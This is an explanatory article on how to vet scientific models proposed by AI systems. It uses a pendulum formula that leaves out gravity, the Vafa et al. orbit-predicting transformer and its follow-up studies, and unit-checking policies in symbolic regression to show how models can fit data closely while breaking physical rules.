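# Vetting AI-generated scientific models that fit the data but break the rules of their field

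## Why a close fit can hide a wrong model

A scientific model is a simplified description of some part of the world that people can use to calculate things they have not measured. It can be one equation, a set of equations for how a system changes over time, a network of chemical reactions, or a computer simulation. Each of these contains variables, relations between them, and numbers adjusted to match observations. The variables and the form of the relations make up the *model structure*. Getting the structure right is much harder than adjusting the numbers, which is mostly routine.

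AI systems now propose models of all these kinds faster than people can check them. The usual first test of a proposed model is its *fit*, or how closely it reproduces the data used to build it. The training error measures fit as the gap between the model's output and those data. A computer can usually calculate this error in moments, and most automated searches try to minimize it. But a model can have a tiny training error and still leave out a quantity that the outcome depends on, or break a physical law.

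### How AI systems produce models

The oldest method is *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data, rather than only for the coefficients of a formula that a person has already chosen. As Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, the program receives a table of inputs and outputs and a stock of building blocks (addition, multiplication, logarithms, sines and so on), then tries out combinations. An early example was BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues developed. King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that it recovered the form of well-known laws by searching for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. Many current programs use an evolutionary method instead. They start with a population of random formulas,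 score each one, drop the worst, then mutate and recombine the rest over many generations. Often they also penalise length, because a short formula should be less able to fit noise.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can also write equations. In LLM-SR, a language model proposes equations and improves them over successive rounds. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in this approach. A language model can use a plain-language description of the problem, but its user has less control over which kinds of formula it favours, and rewording the prompt can change the result. Given a table with the headings "pendulum length" and "period", the model will probably just reproduce the textbook law. Such recall helps much less with a system that no textbook covers.

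Agents are programs built around a language model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and code. Some also run experiments. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that cover the whole cycle, from hypothesis through experiment to revised hypothesis, and traces them back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Unlike a program with a fixed table of data, Adam could perform an *intervention*, an experiment that sets or disturbs a variable instead of only observing it.

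### A pendulum formula without gravity

Suppose a program receives the periods of pendulums between 0.9 and 1.1 m long, all timed in the same laboratory, and returns

T = 1.003 + 1.003 L

where T is the time in seconds for one full swing there and back, and L is the length in metres. The textbook law for small swings is

T = 2π √(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s² at the Earth's surface.

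The program's formula is the tangent line to the textbook law at a length of 1 m. There the law gives a period of 2.006 s, and because the period grows with the square root of the length, the slope in seconds per metre is half that number, 1.003. (A least-squares fit would change the constants slightly, in the third decimal place.) At 0.9 m the line gives 1.906 s and the law gives 1.903 s. At 1.1 m the line gives 2.106 s and the law gives 2.104 s. The largest error is about 0.14%, far too small to notice when timing a single swing with a stopwatch.

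The formula goes badly wrong away from those lengths. It gives a period of 5.02 s for a 4 m pendulum, 25% above the true value of 4.01 s, and one second for a pendulum of no length. A 1 m pendulum on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², has a period of 4.9 s, but the formula still gives 2.0 s because it does not include gravity. Gravity never varied in the data, so the search could not have improved the fit by including it.

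Many other formulas would also have passed. The table compares the straight line with two of them and with the textbook law.

| Formula | Worst error, 0.9 to 1.1 m | Period at zero length | Period at 4 m | 1 m pendulum on the Moon | Constants with units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.003 + 1.003 L | 0.14% | 1.00 s | 5.02 s (25% high) | 2.01 s | two |
| 4.012 L/(1 + L) | 0.14% | 0 s | 3.21 s (20% low) | 2.01 s | two |
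| 2.006 √L | under 0.01% | 0 s | 4.01 s | 2.01 s | one |
| 2π √(L/g) | reference | 0 s | 4.01 s | 4.94 s | none |

Between 0.9 and 1.1 m, no two of these formulas differ by more than about 0.005 s. If the timings are good to a hundredth of a second, the data can't distinguish among them. This is a failure of *identifiability*, which is whether the available data are enough to single out one candidate model. Better data can sometimes fix this. Timing a hundred swings instead of one would shrink the error per swing a hundredfold, enough to show that the square root fits better than the straight line.

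However, even perfectly precise measurements in that laboratory could not distinguish 2.006 √L from the textbook law, because the two formulas are the same when g is fixed at 9.81. Gravity is an *essential variable* here, meaning a quantity that affects the outcome even if it hardly varies in the data. Measurements from a second laboratory at a different latitude would have helped, because g rises by about half a percent from the equator to the poles. That changes the period by about a quarter of a percent, which careful timing would detect.

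A preference for short formulas does not fix this and can make it worse. Replacing 2.006 with 2π/√g makes the formula longer without improving the fit, so a search that penalises length will leave out gravity even if the table has a column for g. The choice of building blocks also matters, because a search that cannot use square roots may well settle for the straight line.

Cornelio and colleagues cite a more general proof that, for systems that change over time, recovering the governing equations from data alone is feasible only when the system is chaotic. For other such systems, finding the equations requires some knowledge from outside the data.

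### What each check would expose

The rest of these cases depend on that outside knowledge, or *domain structure*, which is what a field already knows any valid model must respect: units, symmetries, conservation laws, required variables, and limiting cases (situations so extreme or so simple that the answer is obvious). Bartlett and colleagues list much the same items as things to build into the search itself. They also report that participants at a Royal Society meeting in April 2025 agreed that good interpolation does not guarantee sensible extrapolation or physical plausibility.

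*Dimensional consistency* requires both sides of an equation, and all terms added together, to have the same units. The straight line meets this requirement only if one of its constants is 1.003 seconds and the other is 1.003 seconds per metre, and nothing in the problem explains where those seconds come from. No formula can turn a length alone into a time. A checker who does not accept unexplained constants with units would therefore reject all three faulty formulas and learn that some quantity with time in its units is missing, though not which one. A machine can do this check without any measurements, since it needs only the formula and the units of each column.

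A closely related idea is *invariance*, the property that a law keeps its form under a change such as a shift, a rotation or new units. The textbook law has the same form in feet as in metres, but the slope of the straight line changes to 0.306 when lengths are in feet.

Checking the limiting case at zero length takes no extra work either, provided someone has written down that the period must shrink to zero there. This check rules out the straight line, but 4.012 L/(1 + L) passes. To rule out that formula, the checker needs a *held-out regime*, a range of conditions that the modeller keeps out of fitting and uses only for testing. Measurements from a few pendulums around 4 m long would rule out both that formula and the straight line, while 2.006 √L would still fit.

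An experiment can reveal the fault in 2.006 √L only if it changes the gravity acting on the pendulum. An experimenter can do this cheaply on Earth by swinging the pendulum on a light rigid rod and tilting the plane of its swing 60° away from the vertical. Only half of gravity then acts along that plane, and the period of a 1 m pendulum rises to 2.84 s. But the experimenter has to suspect that gravity affects the period before thinking to run this test.

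### Three kinds of fault

The straight line has three faults at once, and it is worth pulling them apart because they need different checks.

The formula 2.006 √L has a *missing variable*, the strength of gravity. It has the right form and the right limit, and its predictions hold for any length on Earth. The error appears only when gravity changes. Sometimes nobody has measured the missing quantity. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, and where the pendulum goes next depends on both. In a model built from photographs, speed is a *latent state*, a variable that drives a system but that nobody measures directly. It can be worked out from two photographs taken in quick succession, but not from more photographs of single instants.

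A *broken constraint* can occur without any missing variable. If a slow timer adds one millisecond to the period given by the textbook pendulum law, the result is still accurate to about 0.05% at 1 m, more accurate at 4 m, and more accurate still on the Moon. It fails only at zero length, where the period should be zero. The fault is harmless here, but in a simulation that feeds each output back in as the next input, small violations can add up. A simulated pendulum that gains 0.05% of its energy on every swing looks accurate over one swing but has twice its initial energy after about 1,400. Finding this kind of fault requires a clear statement of the rule but often no new data.

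The remaining fault is a *wrong form that is right only locally*, such as 4.012 L/(1 + L) for a pendulum's period. This formula includes the length L and correctly gives zero at zero length, but it levels off as L grows, so no pendulum could have a period longer than about four seconds. The error appears only some way outside the fitted range, so the checker has to decide how far out to test and in which direction. Neural networks can have the same fault, which is harder to see because they have no short formula to read. One network trained on orbits predicted them well but implied the wrong law of gravity.

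The textbook law is itself accurate only for small swings. A pendulum that swings out to 90° on each side takes about 18% longer than the law predicts. A units check can't reveal this error because angles have no units, so the units still balance when the formula leaves the angle out. Errors in the treatment of angles are therefore a *blind spot* of that check, meaning a kind of error that it misses every time. Repeating a check helps against carelessness and random noise, but not against a blind spot.

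### Cheap proposals, slow checks

The *overseer* is the person or institution that decides whether others may rely on an AI-proposed model, such as a journal, a regulator, or the head of a laboratory with one machine and a long queue to use it. An overseer can check one pendulum formula in an afternoon or less, but formulas now arrive in bulk, and most of them describe systems less familiar than a pendulum.

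Cornelio and colleagues argue that verification has become the bottleneck of science. By verification they mean testing a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theory or measurements. Scientists traditionally derived a few hypotheses from theory and then tested them, they say, so testing roughly kept pace. Generative AI now produces far more hypotheses, many with little connection to established theory, and experts still have to sort them by hand. Unless verification speeds up too, the extra hypotheses won't lead to more discoveries, so they propose automating as much of it as possible.

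The paper is convincing about formulas that merely fit the data, but less so when it says that "plausibility without proof cannot serve as the foundation of knowledge". Proof is a realistic standard in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. But the paper concedes that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms and that theories in biology are less formal than those in physics. Most of what biologists know would not meet a standard of proof.

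Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but about 25% said it had shrunk. Those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of this group spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output. For someone with the average saving, a quarter is about an hour and three quarters a week.

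The survey may have sampled too many frequent AI users because, as Hall notes, its respondents came from online panels. Their answers are self-reports and cover hypotheses of every sort, not just equations and simulations. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality determines whether the backlog calls for more laboratories or for better filters to remove formulas like 1.003 + 1.003 L before they reach one.

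Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed logs of more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers on paper or at the bench, which would not appear in the logs.

The speed of checking depends heavily on the field. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the gap between proposing and validating as widening in most disciplines. It treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because much of their validation can run on a computer. In biology, even automated laboratories have to wait for cells to grow. Google DeepMind sells the tools that do the proposing, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

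The pendulum example suggests that some checks also take more effort than others. A machine can check units and limiting cases almost instantly once someone has written down the rules. Testing a model in held-out regimes requires new measurements, and finding a missing variable requires someone to think of it. One shortcut is to use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades or ranks another system's output. Running one takes little more effort than generating the proposals, and it might well identify gravity as the missing variable. But it has probably learned from much the same text as the system it is grading, so both may miss the same errors.

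## A model that predicts orbits but implies the wrong law of gravity

An overseer could read the faulty pendulum formulas because they were short, but can only work out indirectly what a neural network with a hundred million adjustable numbers has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and tried it on planetary orbits, where physicists have known the correct law since 1687.

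*Foundation models* are large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Developers now build them for chemistry, biology and physics, often hoping that a network trained only to predict will learn the mechanism behind the data. Astronomy offers a precedent, since Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well and later helped Newton find a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides.

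### A network that forecasts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so a planet's path became a string of symbols, or tokens. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on 20 billion of these tokens. It had 109 million parameters, and its only task was to predict the next token.

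It did this very well on solar systems outside the training set, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a crude baseline that repeats the planet's last known position. But these test systems came from the same random procedure as the training systems, with the same ranges of masses and distances, so the results don't show how well the model predicts outside those ranges.

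In Newton's theory, the *state* of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine where they go next. The training data contain only positions, so the masses and velocities are latent states that the network would have to infer from the motion.

### The inductive bias probe

Any limited set of data leaves open what happens elsewhere, and every learning method tends to fill that gap in some ways rather than others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and sees a few readings of an unknown quantity for some planets will guess that it depends on mass, position and velocity. The *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network fills the gap in the same way:

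1. The tester postulates a state and a way to compute it for every input.
2. The tester makes up many small datasets in which the outcome depends only on that state. For the orbits there were 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the outcome in each dataset was a different weighted sum of the state variables.
3. The tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
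4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same set of held-out inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, the tester measures how close the copies' predictions are. The tester then compares the result with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state directly and has nothing to infer.

Many functions fit 100 examples, so step 4 has no single right prediction. The pattern over all the copies matters instead. Inputs with nearly the same state should get nearly the same predictions.

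In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa illustrates this with a frog on a row of lily pads. Suppose there are five pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out each move (right, left or stay), and the network receives only the calls. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on pad 2, while "right, right" ends on pad 3. The tester labels every pad 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on some examples, and repeats this many times with new labels.

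*Respecting state* means that the network gives the two pad 2 sequences matching labels in every repetition. *Distinguishing state* means that its labels for pad 2 and pad 3 are independent, so they differ in about half of the repetitions, as random labels do. Both measures are needed because a network that labels every sequence 1 respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

Vafa and colleagues scaled both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. With five pads, a transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

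An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict accurately without capturing the system behind its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on game records until nearly all their predicted moves were legal, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions contained errors, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. Training had rewarded only correct next moves, and predicting those doesn't require telling apart two boards with the same legal moves.

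The orbit network also did badly on the probe. Its fine-tuned copies tended to make similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly identical states.

### Fine-tuning the network on forces

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravity itself. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The simpler of two tests used the planets of our own solar system. The network received the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit and had to predict the rest. The forces were on a scale where the largest on each orbit equals 1, which removes the masses from the problem. All that remains is an arrow that points at the Sun and shrinks with the square of the distance. The network's arrows were still poor. A crude oracle,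 which looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true state, did well with the same number of labels.

For the larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions, with both masses and the distance available as inputs. Five runs on different samples gave five different formulas. Two of them appear here beside Newton's law.

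| Source of the force values | Formula, up to a constant factor | Missing variables |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | none |
| Network, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| Network, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |

All five formulas omit at least one of the masses, and three omit distance. A physicist would reject the formulas from the second and fourth samples on sight. In the second, a planet close to its star is pulled as strongly as one at the edge of the system. The outer cosine also stays between 0.54 and 1, so no change of mass can double the force. In the fourth, gravity switches from attraction to repulsion and back as the distance grows.

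The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search program didn't cause the error. But the comparison is uneven, because the oracle receives the masses and the model doesn't. Heavy and light planets orbit a star in almost the same way, so no model could recover a planet's mass from positions alone. This is a failure of identifiability, like the one in the pendulum laboratory.

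Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move and their motion reveals the masses. Its predictions gave the formula m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance, as gravity does, but still omits one of the two masses.

The symbolic regression found five unrelated formulas in five samples of the network's predictions, which suggests that no short formula describes those predictions and that the search was fitting their errors. The researchers conclude instead that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. They call the samples galaxies, but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the predictions had followed one simple law, even a wrong one, the search should have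 found roughly the same formula each time. An overseer who doesn't know the right law can easily check for this problem by repeating the symbolic regression on several random samples and distrusting any formula that keeps changing.

An appendix describes a similar test of three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The July version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that symbolic regression on the predictions gave the formula m₁ for both o3 and Gemini, and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Neither formula includes distance, although Newton's law of gravity was certainly in the training data of all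 three models.

This is weak evidence. The experiment used only five solar systems. In three of them, the true force varied by about 10% or less over the whole record, while it differed more than tenfold between systems, so a formula that ignores distance loses little accuracy on such data. Much stronger models have since replaced the three that were tested.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the orbit network failed but attribute this to choices in its design and training, starting with the division of coordinates into bins. Nothing in the network's initial settings marks bin 3,500 as the neighbour of bin 3,501, so it has to learn the order of the bins from data. In the released network, they looked for a direction in the internal representation of the bins that matched the true coordinate. The best match had an R² of only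 about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't recover distances reliably.

Fewer bins would help, and so would raw coordinates, although Vafa and colleagues had tried raw coordinates and found that they worked worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that feed back into later predictions until the simulated planet falls into its sun or flies off. They countered this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, raw coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

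The repaired network still behaved more like Kepler than Newton. When it could use 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). So Liu and colleagues cut its *context*, the number of past positions it can use, to two. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough if the interval Δt is short, because

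next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a context of two, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The equation also shows how hard it was to detect the force in the original data. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, observed once a week, the last term is about 0.0145 AU, barely more than the 0.0143 AU width of each bin. At Jupiter's distance the term is 27 times smaller, so the bend that gravity puts in a week's path is much smaller than a bin. Fitting a long stretch of the orbit was probably the best way to predict the next token.

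Liu and colleagues disagree with Vafa's team less than their framing suggests. They present their result as evidence against the idea that general-purpose transformers cannot learn such laws, but Vafa told MIT that his team was asking only whether models have made the leap from predictions to mechanisms so far, not whether they can. Liu and colleagues agree that good prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the mechanism. They also acknowledge that their method finds only what the researcher already knows to look for, that the network never outputs a law, and that their simulations used one time interval where the original study used two.

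The measurements also differ. Liu and colleagues looked for force inside the network, whereas the inductive bias probe tests what a network does with a new task. Vafa and colleagues had avoided looking inside the network because it may contain information it doesn't use.

Every simulated star in the reply's orbit data has the same mass, so the "Newtonian" network could not learn how gravity depends on mass. This is a bigger gap, and the reply does not list it among its limitations. The pendulum formula 2.006 √L has a similar gap because it leaves out gravity.

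The repair also relied on domain structure. A context of two is the right choice because Newton's law of motion involves acceleration, and someone has to know that beforehand. The networks with longer contexts had lower forecast errors, so an automated search that ranked the networks by forecast error would have selected a Keplerian one.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the next-token training but added physics in other ways. Their network was almost the same size but learned from only 100,000 orbits. One version also had to predict angular momentum, a measure of a planet's motion around its star that stays constant along an orbit. This cut the mean squared forecast error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although the 1.08 is an average over three training runs with vastly different results. When both versions received velocities and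 masses as inputs, the error was 0.23 without angular momentum and 0.14 with it, and the version with angular momentum had the lower error in only three of five runs. Some of the original benefit may therefore have come from the extra information.

The networks still predicted force poorly. After fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit, the plain network's force arrows had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how the network's representation changes over time, reached 0.54. A constant error of 57° would give the same score, and the correct direction is always towards the star. The direction of the force doesn't depend on mass, and Christou and colleagues leave the effect of mass on its strength to further tests.

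### Using the probe when nobody knows the law

The inductive bias probe requires a list of the state variables and a way to compute them, but not the law that connects them. This makes it useful in the many fields where researchers know roughly which quantities matter but not how they combine. An overseer in such a field can postulate a state and run the probe. A good score supports the candidate, but a bad one shows only that the network doesn't extrapolate from that particular state. It doesn't show what the network uses instead, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

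Comparing a network with an oracle can't reveal a variable that nobody has thought of, because that variable would be missing from the postulated state and therefore from the oracle as well. In the pendulum laboratory, a network and an oracle could agree perfectly while both left out gravity.

Once someone has specified the state, a machine can run the rest of the probe, provided the overseer can fine-tune the network. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the three commercial language models, and they judged the full probe too expensive to run on them anyway.

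It is also unclear how much a probe score predicts. The paper reports that networks with better scores adapt better to new tasks, such as working out which colour has more pieces on an Othello board, but its Othello figures don't really support this. Among the trained networks, a simple recurrent network had the best combined score and the lowest accuracy on all three new tasks. The transformer trained on game records had a worse combined score than one that had never seen a game, but it was right 96% of the time on the piece-counting task, compared with 75% for the other. The paper's correlations are unsigned, so they don't show whether a better score goes with better or worse performance.

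Vafa told MIT that he proposes testing models and training methods on problems with known answers. If one does well there, people can have more faith in it where the answer is unknown. That seems reasonable for choosing between training methods, but it is a weaker reason to approve a particular model, because a good result on planets would be little evidence of how the model handles a fluid. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical dynamics and 25 test regimes, and found that their performance depended heavily on the conditions. Larger networks and more pretraining helped in some regimes but did not make the models reliably robust outside their training data.

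The held-out tests are direct evidence that the original orbit forecasts work for solar systems like those in the training set. The model's failure on a different task after fine-tuning does not cancel that evidence. In a social media post announcing the paper, Vafa (2025) wrote that Newton "didn't add much" for someone who cares only about orbits.

The failure matters more when somebody wants to use the forecasts outside the conditions the network was trained on. For example, the simulations left out the pull of planets on each other, so a close pass between two giant planets would be unlike anything in the training data. A network with a working model of gravity might predict that correctly, but there is no reason to expect this one to. Even so, an overseer would learn more from testing the forecasts on close passes than from fine-tuning the network on forces.

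Such tests can also reveal large errors within the training range. One of the networks that Christou and colleagues trained had a mean squared error of 0.20 AU² in the standard 128-step test. On very elongated orbits the error was 1.63 AU² over only 64 steps, although orbits of that shape were within the training range. The force test would not have shown which orbits the network predicts poorly.

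The standard should be stricter for a formula extracted from a network, because people will apply it far beyond the data that produced it. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review of the field, says any such formula must hold in held-out regimes and limiting cases and have consistent dimensions. The formula sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) would fail the check on dimensions unless the checker allows its constants to have units.

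## Checking units: Newton's law of gravitation and the constants that defeat the check

A checker who allows constants to have units can make even the orbit network's sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) pass. The checker can read 8569.2 as a length, multiply 1/m₁ by a constant in kilogram-metres, divide the sum by one metre and multiply the sine by a constant in newtons. Similar changes work on almost any formula, so how strict the check is depends on its rule about constants.

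### Units as a set of linear equations

*Dimensional analysis* examines formulas through the units of their quantities. A program does this by giving each quantity a list of exponents for mass, length and time. (Electricity and temperature need further entries.) For Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂/r², the lists are:

| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force F | 1 | 1 | −2 |
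| Masses m₁ and m₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance r | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gravitational constant G | −1 | 3 | −2 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and squaring a quantity doubles its exponents. The program may add two quantities only if their lists match. Sines, logarithms and exponentials need an argument whose exponents are all zero. For example, eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so if x were a length, the sum would add a plain number to a length and an area.

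Suppose a search tries to write the force as a product of powers, m₁ᵃ m₂ᵇ rᶜ. Austel, Cornelio and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization*, turn the requirement of matching units into one equation for each base unit:

- mass: a + b = 1
- length: c = 1
- time: 0 = −2

The last equation has no solution, because the units of force include seconds and those of mass and distance do not. The program can therefore discard every formula of this kind, including m₁m₂/r² (Newton's law without its constant), without looking at the data.

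If G is also available, with an exponent d, the equations become a + b − d = 1, c + 3d = 1 and −2d = −2. The solution is d = 1, c = −2 and a + b = 2. Units alone determine the inverse square of the distance, but not how the two masses share the exponent 2, so G m₁²/r² also passes the check. Because the exponents are whole numbers or simple fractions, a computer can solve such systems exactly, with no tolerance to choose.

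### Buckingham's theorem

The physicist Edgar Buckingham published a more general result in 1914, which also covers formulas that are not products of powers. Suppose a law relates n quantities, and at most k of them have independent units, meaning that none of those k units can be made by combining the others. The *Buckingham pi theorem* states that the law is equivalent to a relation among n − k dimensionless combinations of the quantities.

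The proof relies on the freedom to choose units, since a valid law has the same form in all of them. For gravitation, take m₁ as the unit of mass, r as the unit of length, and √(r³/(G m₁)) as the unit of time, which makes G equal to 1. Three of the five quantities now equal 1. The force can therefore depend only on the second mass, whose value in the new units is m₂/m₁. The new unit of force is G m₁²/r², so in any units

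F = (G m₁²/r²) × φ(m₂/m₁)

where φ is some function that the units do not determine. The same argument works for any law: setting k quantities to 1 leaves n − k numbers.

Newton's law is the case φ(x) = x. The formula F = G(m₁² + m₂²)/r² also has this form, and so does a force that doesn't depend on the second mass. Measurements have to determine φ, but φ has one variable, while the original problem had three.

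### Constants that repair any formula

The derivation assumed that G was on the list. Newton published his law without knowing G's value, and a program that looks for new laws may not have the relevant constant either. Developers can address this by letting the program fit constants that have their own units.

Austel and colleagues show what this costs. Compare the true law with an absurd rival:

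F = h₁ m₁m₂/r²

F = h₂ m₁/m₂ + h₃ m₂r

If h₂ and h₃ are positive, the pull in the second formula grows with distance. Both formulas fail the unit check if constants can't have units (if every h equals 1, say), but both pass if h₂ can be in newtons and h₃ in one over seconds squared. Austel and colleagues write that dimensional analysis "conveys essentially no information" when every term may have such a constant.

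Their program has a setting for this. In their main tests, on equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, they let constants have units but allowed only one fitted constant per formula. This limit would have excluded the absurd rival, which needs two, but not h m₁m₂/r or any other single product of powers, because one constant can always supply the missing units.

AI Feynman, an earlier program that Austel and colleagues used for comparison, forbids constants with units but receives the value and units of G as an input. The check can then reject any formula with inconsistent units, but, as they point out, the program can't discover G. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) also requires consistent units whenever the dimensions of the variables are known, then tests formulas against theory.

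### Two policies on the same planets

*A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both policies on one table of NASA planetary data. Its program, FIND, looked for a formula for a planet's mass m from its diameter d, density ρ, surface gravity g, escape velocity vₑ and length of day t. Under the strict policy, FIND considered only combinations of these variables whose units already came to kilograms. Under the loose policy, it looked for the best fit first and then gave the constant whatever units made the two sides match, so checking units could not rule out any formula.

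| Formula for the mass (SI units) | Policy | What theory gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 d³ρ | strict | π/6, or 0.52, for a sphere |
| 3.75 × 10⁹ d vₑ² | loose | 1/(4G), or 3.75 × 10⁹ |
| 4.04 × 10⁹ d²g | loose | 1/(4G), or 3.75 × 10⁹ |
| 6.8 × 10²⁶ vₑ²/t² | loose | no known derivation |

Under the strict policy, the program could not find the second and third formulas, which are correct, because both need G and the table of planets doesn't include it. Under the loose policy, it also found more formulas that fit closely when it searched for other quantities. Xiao and colleagues found 58 formulas in the planetary data and could derive 57 of them from theory.

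The remaining formula, in the last row of the table, fits with an R² of 0.9999, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that it could inspire new astronomy. They acknowledge that it holds mainly for the distant, massive planets and that the smaller ones "deviate to some extent", especially Mercury and Venus. But the error for Venus is large. Venus has an escape velocity of 10.4 km/s and a day that lasts 117 Earth days, so the formula gives it a mass of about 7 × 10²⁰ kg, nearly 7,000 times too small. The full fitted version also subtracts 1.38 × 10²⁴ kg, which makes the mass of Venus negative.

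This barely affects R² because Jupiter and Saturn are so much heavier than everything else in the table. In effect, the program matched four giant planets after trying many combinations of exponents, so the match is more likely a coincidence than a new law. A strict check would have rejected the formula, along with the two correct ones that need G.

The strict policy also saves time. When the program looked for formulas for a planet's diameter, it needed 80 search steps under the strict policy and 464 under the loose one. After a preliminary step that picked out the most useful variables, the numbers fell to 6 and 173.

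### What unit checks gain

Cheng and Alkhalifah (2024), in *Discovery of physically interpretable wave equations*, removed the unit check from their own program to see what would happen. They were trying to recover the equation for sound waves in two dimensions,

uₜₜ = v²(uₓₓ + u_zz)

where u is the disturbance, v is the wave speed, and each pair of subscripts stands for a second derivative in time or space. The data came from simulated waves in a uniform medium where v was 2 km/s. An earlier version of the program had returned 3.999 in place of v², which is accurate for that medium and useless for any other. The new version could choose powers of v up to the fourth, each multiplied by a plain number, and it discarded any equation with unbalanced units.

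With all the data, the program found 0.985v² with the unit check and 0.246v⁴ without it. With a tenth of the data, it found 0.983v² with the check and 0.524v³ without it. At 2 km/s, all four expressions come to between 3.9 and 4.2, so the fit gives almost no reason to prefer one to another. In rock where waves travel at 4 km/s, however, 0.246v⁴ implies a speed of 7.9 km/s.

The unit check settled the power of v, which more data from the same medium could not have done. It worked only because the strict policy did not let 0.246 have units of its own. Otherwise, v⁴ would have passed. Data from a medium with varying speeds could also have settled the question. Cheng and Alkhalifah did recover the right equation from such a medium, but with the unit check switched on.

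*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) measured the effect on a much larger set of problems. In its program, SYMLANG, a language model proposes equations within a grammar, a set of rules for which expressions are allowed. The rules cover units, symmetry and parity (whether a function changes sign when its input does). Together they removed an average of 71.3% of candidates before any fitting. On 133 simulated systems with 10% noise, SYMLANG recovered the exact form of the equation 83.7% of the time. Without the grammar, this fell to 66.2% and the program took 4.2 times as long.

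Baig and Gillani attribute most of the pruning among short expressions to the unit rules but give no separate figure for units. They also trained the language model on equations from two of the collections that supplied the test systems, so both recovery rates may be inflated. The gap between the rates should be less affected.

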